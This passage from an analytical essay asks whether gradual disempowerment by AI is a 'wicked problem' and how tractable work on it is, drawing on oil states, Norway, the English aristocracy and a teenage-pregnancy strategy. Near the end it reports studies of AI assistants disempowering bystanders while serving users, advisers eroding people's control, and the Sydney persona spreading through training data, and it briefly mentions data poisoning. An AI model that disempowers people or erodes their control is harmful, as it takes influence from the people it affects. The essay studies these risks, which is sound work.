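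The recovery of people's influence in those 36 countries offers limited reassurance about AI. Oil fields run down whether or not a ruler wants them to, and the government must then find other revenue. Profits from AI need not decline, so whatever restored people's influence in those countries might never happen with AI.

### What a country would copy from Norway

In 1995, Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its GDP, a larger share than in Ecuador or Indonesia, and Norway remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Frederick van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that succeeded where many others did badly. Norway's best-known remedy is its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that parliament created by law in 1990. The government pays its oil revenue into the fund, which invests the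 money abroad, and the government aims to spend only the expected return.

A country could save the revenue from a tax on AI profits in the same way. If it saved 100 billion a year for 20 years, it would have 2,000 billion before any investment gains. A 3 per cent return would then provide 60 billion a year indefinitely, including in years when the tax raised nothing.

However, Norway had been a parliamentary democracy since 1884 when oil companies made their first big discovery in its waters in 1969. Before the oil money arrived, Norwegians already had courts, a free press and competitive elections, and were used to paying taxes and debating how to spend them. Many oil states have a fund but lack these institutions and habits. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich countries have stabilisation or sovereign wealth funds and use them to keep their budgets steady when revenue falls, which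 also protects their political institutions from the shock. In Norway, a fund helps preserve public savings for later generations, but in an autocracy it may help the ruler survive a fall in the oil price. A government that copied only the fund might get either result.

Alaska's fund pays most residents an equal dividend each year, which looks more like a personal entitlement. But the governor vetoed about half of it in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaskans could respond by voting, which they could have done without a dividend, so the payment gave them income but little extra control.

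Today's democracies in some ways resemble Norway in 1969, which had its institutions in place before the oil money. That is a reason to set up a fund early, while voters can still insist on the terms. But the Norwegian case can't show whether those institutions would have lasted if the state had stopped needing its citizens' work and taxes. Oil revenue replaced some of their taxes, but the country still taxed their wages and needed them as nurses, teachers, engineers, police officers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, another country could copy Norway's fund and parliament but lack the dependence on citizens that had helped keep both accountable. This may be the kind of overriding difference that Rittel and Webber had in mind.

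### Landowners who kept their land

Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy is a precedent for losing influence while keeping property. The landowners controlled Parliament and owned most of the land, which is more protection than ordinary people would have against AI. Yet in 1846 a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices, and therefore farm rents, high. Many landed families stayed rich for generations afterwards, as people would under relative disempowerment.

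The aristocracy's wealth was mostly in land while the growth was in factories and railways. This seems to imply that a public fund meant to preserve people's influence should own shares in AI companies, not only in the industries they are replacing. But the landowners lost their influence to other people who needed workers, and those workers eventually won the vote. The English case offers no evidence about who would gain political power if the companies that gained influence needed hardly anyone.

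### How different AI is allowed to be

Kulveit and colleagues use these precedents while also arguing that AI differs from every earlier technology. They write that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". If nobody has seen it absent, oil states cannot be examples of its absence. If AI is unlike anything before it, a sceptic can reply that we can learn nothing about it from oil and land.

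Both claims can be true if the precedents are cases of partial loss. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three things citizens provide to a state: tax revenue, the people who staff its security forces, and the people who make and apply its laws. Oil replaces only the revenue. A ruler with unlimited oil money still needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and judges and officials, who use their own discretion. The evidence from oil states can therefore indicate whether citizens gain or lose influence when a state needs less from them, but not how much they would lose if AI replaced all three contributions, because the state's need for soldiers and officials may have partly made up for the lost influence of taxpayers.

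Kulveit and colleagues can still claim that the problem is new, but only in its breadth, since no earlier machine could replace people in most of their roles at once. That claim is only as strong as the prediction that AI will be able to do so.

The claim is strongest for culture. Printing presses and cameras changed how people spread ideas, but people still had to do the spreading, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep such an ideology going by themselves. Their early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. Models from other companies can now adopt the persona after a few lines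 of prompting. Sydney spread partly because AI systems can reproduce it easily, and it is hard to think of an older cultural pattern that spread for that reason.

It is unreasonable to accept only the precedents that support one side. Anyone who treats the oil states as a warning should also accept that established democracies have mostly coped with oil, and that citizens tended to regain influence when production fell. If they dismiss those findings because AI is different, they have to give up much of the warning too. The same applies to optimists who expect AI to benefit workers because steam and electricity eventually did.

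Gradual disempowerment meets the seventh criterion, that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Oil states and the landed aristocracy offer useful lessons, especially about building institutions before the money arrives, but in both cases the powerful still needed a large number of people. AI could remove that need, so a remedy that worked for Norway might fail here. The fit is distinctive because some policy problems have close precedents. A finance ministry setting a tax rate, for example, can look at dozens of countries that levy similar taxes on similar people. The fit would be only partial if AI replaced people in a limited range of jobs, since earlier waves of automation would then be a much better guide.

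### A list that nobody can finish

Without a remedy to copy, the minister might ask for a list of every option. Under the sixth criterion, a wicked problem has no such list and no agreed set of permissible moves from which to build one. Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups.

| Group | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Measuring disempowerment | Indicators of human influence in each societal system; early warnings of feedback between systems; studies of earlier technological transitions |
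| Preventing excessive AI influence | Human oversight of critical decisions; limits on what AI systems may do or own; progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors; cultural norms that favour human agency |
| Strengthening human influence | Faster and more representative democratic processes; AI output that people can understand; AI delegates; institutions that are robust to human obsolescence; tools for forecasting and bargaining |
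| Aligning the whole system | Research on how a society of people and AI systems could go on serving people |

Some of the entries are specific actions. A parliament could pass a tax next year, or fund a conditional prediction market, where people bet on what would happen if a particular policy went ahead. But "institutions that are robust to human obsolescence" describes the result a remedy should achieve, and the last group is a plan to look for remedies nobody has thought of yet. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no compelling vision of how highly capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. 80,000 Hours repeats the four groups and finds it unclear which interventions would be best.

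People have kept adding options since January 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggested AI diplomats, a more concrete version of the bargaining tools idea. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that medicine's "do no harm" principle could cover doctors' own skills, an idea with no close equivalent among the four groups. Data poisoning, which opponents of AI have taken up without a policy paper proposing it, has no close equivalent there either.

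Rittel and Webber argue that planners have no criteria for proving that they have considered every solution, so someone has to judge when to stop looking. They also allow that a problem may have no solution because its description requires two incompatible things. For example, a government might want people to have the final say over every important decision, and also want AI to make every decision that AI would make better. It cannot have both when people would overrule the AI's better decision. The government would have to change its description of the problem before it could find a solution.

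A list of solutions can be complete if its categories are very broad. For example, every remedy either limits how far AI replaces people or does not, but that distinction doesn't help a minister draft a law. A complete list of specific laws, taxes and institutions seems out of reach.

The same is true of ordinary engineering, where nobody can list every possible bridge over a river or prove that no better design remains to be found. Engineers built bridges for thousands of years before anyone used prestressed concrete. Mathematicians cannot list every possible proof of a theorem either, although they can check a proof once they have one. If the criterion meant only that people might always think of something new, it would fit almost all creative work, including work that Rittel and Webber considered tame.

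The part about permissible moves is more informative. A bridge engineer can invent a new shape but can't suspend gravity or change the strength of steel. Rittel and Webber's options for reducing street crime include repealing the laws against some acts, which would reduce crime by definition. Gradual disempowerment allows similar moves. If a country decided that an AI delegate's decisions counted as those of the person it represented, official figures for human influence could rise immediately. Some people would call that a real solution, since the delegate pursues the person's interests, while others would call it fraud. People also disagree about whether a government may ban a profitable technology, take AI companies into public ownership or require firms to employ people they don't need. No physical law or agreed set of rules settles which of these moves are permissible.

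Gradual disempowerment meets the sixth criterion, which says that a wicked problem has no complete list of possible solutions and no well-defined set of permissible moves. Setting a tax rate does not meet it, so the fit counts as distinctive. However, the fit is weaker evidence than the tax comparison suggests, because bridge design has no complete list of solutions either. Gradual disempowerment clearly differs from bridge design only in that people dispute which moves are permissible.

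## What the fit implies for tractability

A problem can meet one of Rittel and Webber's criteria and still allow progress. Bridge design, for example, has no complete list of possible solutions, yet engineers keep building good bridges. Someone deciding whether to spend a career or a budget on gradual disempowerment needs to know how much the other criteria limit what that work can achieve, because the same years or money could go to malaria or pandemics instead.

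### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares causes by how much good an extra unit of resources would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so the framework breaks it into three ratios:

> good done ÷ extra money = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra money)

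The share solved and the proportional increase cancel out, leaving the good done per unit of money. The first ratio is the problem's scale. The last is its neglectedness, since an extra £1 million doubles the resources of a field that spends £1 million a year but hardly changes those of one that spends £1 billion.

The middle ratio is tractability. 80,000 Hours calls it solvability and defines it as the share of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the effort. When it adopted this definition, 80,000 Hours suggested 10 to 100 per cent for problems where progress is easy and about 1 per cent for problems where progress is slow.

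Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends £10 million a year on gradual disempowerment, that doubling this would solve 1 per cent of the problem, and that solving all of it would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point. An extra £100,000 raises spending by 1 per cent. If progress is proportional to spending, that solves 0.01 per cent of the problem and cuts the risk by one in a million. If doubling spending would solve only 0.1 per cent of the problem, the same £100,000 cuts the risk by one in ten million. A tenfold error about tractability therefore matters as much as a tenfold error about the size of the catastrophe.

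People often argue only about scale. For example, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Agreeing with this is a reason to rate the problem higher on scale, but not on tractability. 80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest of the three ratios to score because it requires a forecast.

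### Where the criteria enter the formula

To calculate tractability, an analyst has to know what would count as solving the whole problem. Gradual disempowerment has no stopping rule, so the analyst must choose an index of human influence and a score that counts as success. Other people may reasonably choose a different index, because remedies are mostly good or bad rather than true or false. This makes tractability hard to state, but not necessarily low. For example, vaccinating twice as many children saves lives even though nobody has agreed on when a population is healthy enough.

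Slow tests and irreversible steps lower tractability because they reduce what people can learn. Suppose a programme has three rounds of £10 million to spend and two possible remedies, only one of which works. Each round spent on the working remedy solves 2 per cent of the problem. If results arrive after every round, a programme that starts with the right remedy solves 6 per cent, and one that starts with the wrong remedy switches and solves 4 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. If no results arrive in time, a programme that picks at random and keeps to its choice solves either 6 per cent or nothing, for an average of 3 per cent. The average is also 3 per cent if results arrive quickly but a wrong first step is permanent.

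Gradual disempowerment lies somewhere between these cases, because agencies can test small remedies quickly but there may be time to try only a few economy-wide ones.

The problem's uniqueness matters less. 80,000 Hours treats a good track record in a related area as a sign that progress is possible, and a unique problem has no closely related problems to provide one. This makes an estimate of tractability less certain but not necessarily lower, because the framework gives a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The lack of a complete list of possible solutions might even help, because the best one may not have been proposed yet.

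Disagreement about causes can waste money. One foundation might fund a campaign to require officials' approval for every important decision, while another pays to persuade the same officials to leave decisions to trustworthy AI. If the campaigns cancel each other out, both foundations could double their budgets without changing anything.

An analyst can also make a problem look more tractable by defining it more narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could use this to make a problem look more or less pressing; for example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health". Keeping officials' judgment independent in one benefits agency is probably quite tractable, but solving half of that problem would solve only a tiny fraction of gradual disempowerment. The calculation is valid only if scale, tractability and neglectedness all refer to the same problem.

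### One remedy with two signs

The choice of index can change whether a remedy counts as progress. In the earlier example, society A scored 55 for labour's share of income, 20 for decisions made by people and 30 for culture made by people. Suppose a new law gives people more of the decisions, and firms recover the cost by automating other jobs. Society A's score for labour's share of income falls to 50, its score for decisions rises to 35, and its score for culture stays at 30.

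| | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Index before the law | 35 | 46 |
| Index after the law | 38.3 | 44.75 |
| Change | +3.3 | −1.25 |
| Share of the problem solved, if success means 45 | 33 per cent | None: A starts above 45 and ends below it |
| Share of the problem solved, if success means 100 | 5 per cent | −2 per cent |

If labour's share has weight *w* and the other two measures split the rest equally, the index changes by 7.5 − 12.5*w*. The law is an improvement if *w* is below 0.6 and a setback if it is above.

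If passing and enforcing the law required doubling current effort, the last two rows would be estimates of its tractability. With equal weights, the estimate is 33 per cent if success means a score of 45 and 5 per cent if it means 100. This difference is tolerable because it amounts to about 1.6 points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and 80,000 Hours regards a difference of up to 3 points in total score as a close call.

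The disagreement about weights is much more serious. Someone who gives labour's share a weight of 0.7 and sets success at 45 thinks society A had solved the problem until the law brought it back. By that person's standards, doubling the budget for such a law would do more damage, and a logarithmic scale can't represent a negative score.

Some remedies avoid the dispute over weights because they raise one measure without lowering another. If a cheaper version of the law moved society A to 55, 25 and 30, its index would rise by 1.7 with equal weights and by 0.75 with the labour-heavy ones. Funders who can't agree on weights could still agree to pay for such remedies. The gains might be smaller, and these remedies may be rare, since somebody usually has to bear the cost of giving people more to do.

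### Teenage pregnancy in England

Past attempts to solve social problems offer a test of whether "wicked" implies "intractable". *Joined-up policy making*, an Institute for Government case study (Wallace and Hadley, 2026), reports that teenage pregnancy in England was widely seen as intractable in 1997. An earlier government had set a target in 1992 to halve the conception rate among girls under 16, but five years later the rate was no better than in 1991.

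The problem also fits several of Rittel and Webber's criteria. Its causes included poverty, dislike of school, alcohol, poor sex education, and contraception that teenagers found hard to get, and each suggested its own remedy. It was partly a symptom of childhood disadvantage, and it passed disadvantage on to the next generation.

In 1999, the government published a ten-year strategy to halve the conception rate among girls under 18 by 2010. The rate, which counts pregnancies that end in abortion as well as births, was 46.6 per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 17 in 1998. It had halved by 2014, four years late, and by 2020 it was 72 per cent below its 1998 level. It then rose slightly, to 13.9 in 2022.

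Wallace and Hadley attribute the decline to better sex and relationships education, contraceptive services that young people could trust and reach, a coordinator in every local area, clear goals and good data. Both helped to run the strategy, so they have reason to think well of it, but they accept that nobody can say definitively what caused the decline. Over the same period, the share of 15-year-old girls who said they had had sex fell from 40 per cent in 2002 to 18 per cent in 2018, and child poverty, school absence and drinking also fell.

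The decline is good evidence that a problem with many features of wickedness can shrink greatly. It is much weaker evidence of tractability, which depends on how much of the decline the extra effort caused. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports an estimate that the rate fell by 11.4 conceptions per 1,000 for every £100 spent per head, or by 8.2 after allowing for deprivation and region. The lower estimate is about 18 per cent of the 1998 rate, which would make the strategy very effective.

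But statistical comparisons of England with Scotland, Wales and other rich countries suggest that the strategy had little or no effect, because rates fell similarly elsewhere. Scotland and Wales had policies of their own, so comparing England with them can't show what would have happened with no policy. Still, if the comparisons are right, the problem shrank by nearly three-quarters with little or no help from the strategy.

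Whether the strategy succeeded also depends on which goal it is judged by. It aimed to get 60 per cent of teenage mothers into education, employment or training. The share rose from 22.2 per cent in the late 1990s to 32.9 per cent about ten years later, which closed 28 per cent of the gap to the target.

Wickedness alone is therefore not a reason to give up on gradual disempowerment, but people who fund work on it should expect trouble finding out whether their money helps. In England, officials could count the outcome, and researchers had long records and neighbouring countries to compare, yet they still disagree about whether the strategy worked. Anyone trying to preserve human influence over the economy, culture and the state will have worse data and fewer comparisons.

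### Published views on whether effort would help

Kulveit and colleagues know of no plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but believe it is "currently possible to intervene". These views are compatible, since medical researchers in the 1930s also had good reason to look for a polio vaccine before they had one that worked. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing the risk would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society, all based on new fundamental research. That implies low tractability for the policies governments could adopt today and possibly higher tractability for research.

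80,000 Hours reaches a similar position. Its profile of gradual disempowerment lists the possible lack of good solutions as one reason the problem may be less pressing, and its best guess is that people can help most by doing research to understand the problem better. It marks the profile as exploratory and gives no score for tractability.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, suggests "punting work on this" because people may be better able to respond once the problem starts to appear. If everyone stood to lose, they would also have enormous incentives to find a solution. The notes also predict that coordination would be fairly easy, because only a few governments and large AI companies would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. On this view the problem may be quite tractable, but money spent in ten years would achieve more than money spent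 now.

The argument for waiting assumes that people will notice the problem while they can still act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that they may not, because human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. Coordination may also be harder than the essay suggests. Five governments could all want a limit on AI but disagree about which of them should give up the most.

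Whether to wait also depends on the kind of work. Drafting a treaty now could be a waste, because better AI might help lawyers draft it in 2035. But research that records how much influence and skill people have today gets harder with every year of delay. For example, nobody in 2035 will be able to measure how well officials judged disability claims before they started using AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view. It models what happens when institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions. In the model, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without remedies. With two standard remedies, a way to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact issues, this takes 25 to 35 years. The paper concludes that such remedies delay this outcome but do not prevent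 it.

The forecast is speculative, and its exact numbers deserve little trust. Even if they are right, the standard remedies may still be useful because they give a country more time to try new ones. If each trial takes four years, a country with 15 to 20 years has time for three to five trials in sequence, while a country with 25 to 35 years has time for six to eight. The standard remedies would score zero for tractability on an index that recorded only the final outcome, but much higher on one that counted years of continued human influence.

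Jedlička expects public resistance to redirect AI's development. That would be good for the world, but it complicates a funder's decision. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort when it estimates how neglected a problem is, and rates the problem as less tractable if other people are already doing much of the useful work. Suppose researchers spend £10 million a year on gradual disempowerment, while strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns that happen to protect people's influence use resources worth £990 million. Doubling the researchers' budget would raise the total effort by only 1 per cent. The extra research could still achieve a lot if it helped unions or voters choose better demands.

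### Questions researchers can answer now

If research is the best guess, it makes sense to start with questions that have clear answers. Churchman warned against taming only part of a wicked problem, which is a good reason to be careful about what an answer covers. Still, several researchers have already asked smaller questions whose answers could help.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests whether an AI system that helps one person can take influence away from someone else. It uses simple simulated environments where an AI assistant helps a user while a bystander shares the space. When an assistant that could intervene directly tried to infer and advance the user's goal, the bystander was disempowered in 96 per cent of the environments. When the assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, roughly the ability to affect what happens next, the figure was 27 per cent.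 More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

Rittel and Webber would have called this a tame question, because the researchers defined disempowerment in advance, could count the cases, and could easily rerun the simulation. The answer suggests that designers can reduce the harm by choosing a different objective. The simulation doesn't show how often disempowerment happens among real people, who can complain, leave or hire an assistant of their own.

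Another question is how much control a person loses by relying on an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal index for this:

> disempowerment at time *t* = value the person could have secured alone − expected value of continuing with the adviser from time *t*

Both values are based on the person's original goals. If someone could have secured 100 units of value alone and can now expect 90, the index is 10. If good advice has raised the expected value to 120, the index is −20, and the person has gained. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the value a person can guarantee without relying on the advice falls as the adviser's influence grows. It also shows that an outside cap on the adviser's influence would limit this loss.

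The index avoids the argument about weights by judging everything by the person's original goals. It therefore leaves out cases where the adviser gradually changes what the person wants, which the paper leaves for future work. If a user who once wanted to run a business is now content to let AI run it, someone has to decide which goal should count. The question is no longer tame at that point, because mathematics cannot settle it.

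Companies could answer other questions with data they already have. Sharma and colleagues tracked several conditions that may make disempowerment more likely, such as users' dependence on the AI system and their emotional attachment to it. By November 2025, about 4 per cent of user-rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability, the condition that rose most. A change in who gives ratings could explain part of the rise. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of its system and comparing the rates a few months later.

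Military AI may be another good place to start, because armies already keep records of who may authorise what. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in this setting, and suggests that repeated measurements might reveal a loss of control before its worst effects occur. For example, researchers could measure each year how often commanders reject AI recommendations that contain deliberately planted mistakes.

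Small studies like these can make later work more tractable. Suppose a government has £50 million to spend on one of two remedies, and only one of them works. If it chooses at random, it has a 50 per cent chance of picking the right one. A £1 million trial that raised that chance to 80 per cent would use 2 per cent of the budget.

*Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*, a list by one of Kulveit's co-authors, estimates that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of its entries in 10 to 20 hours.
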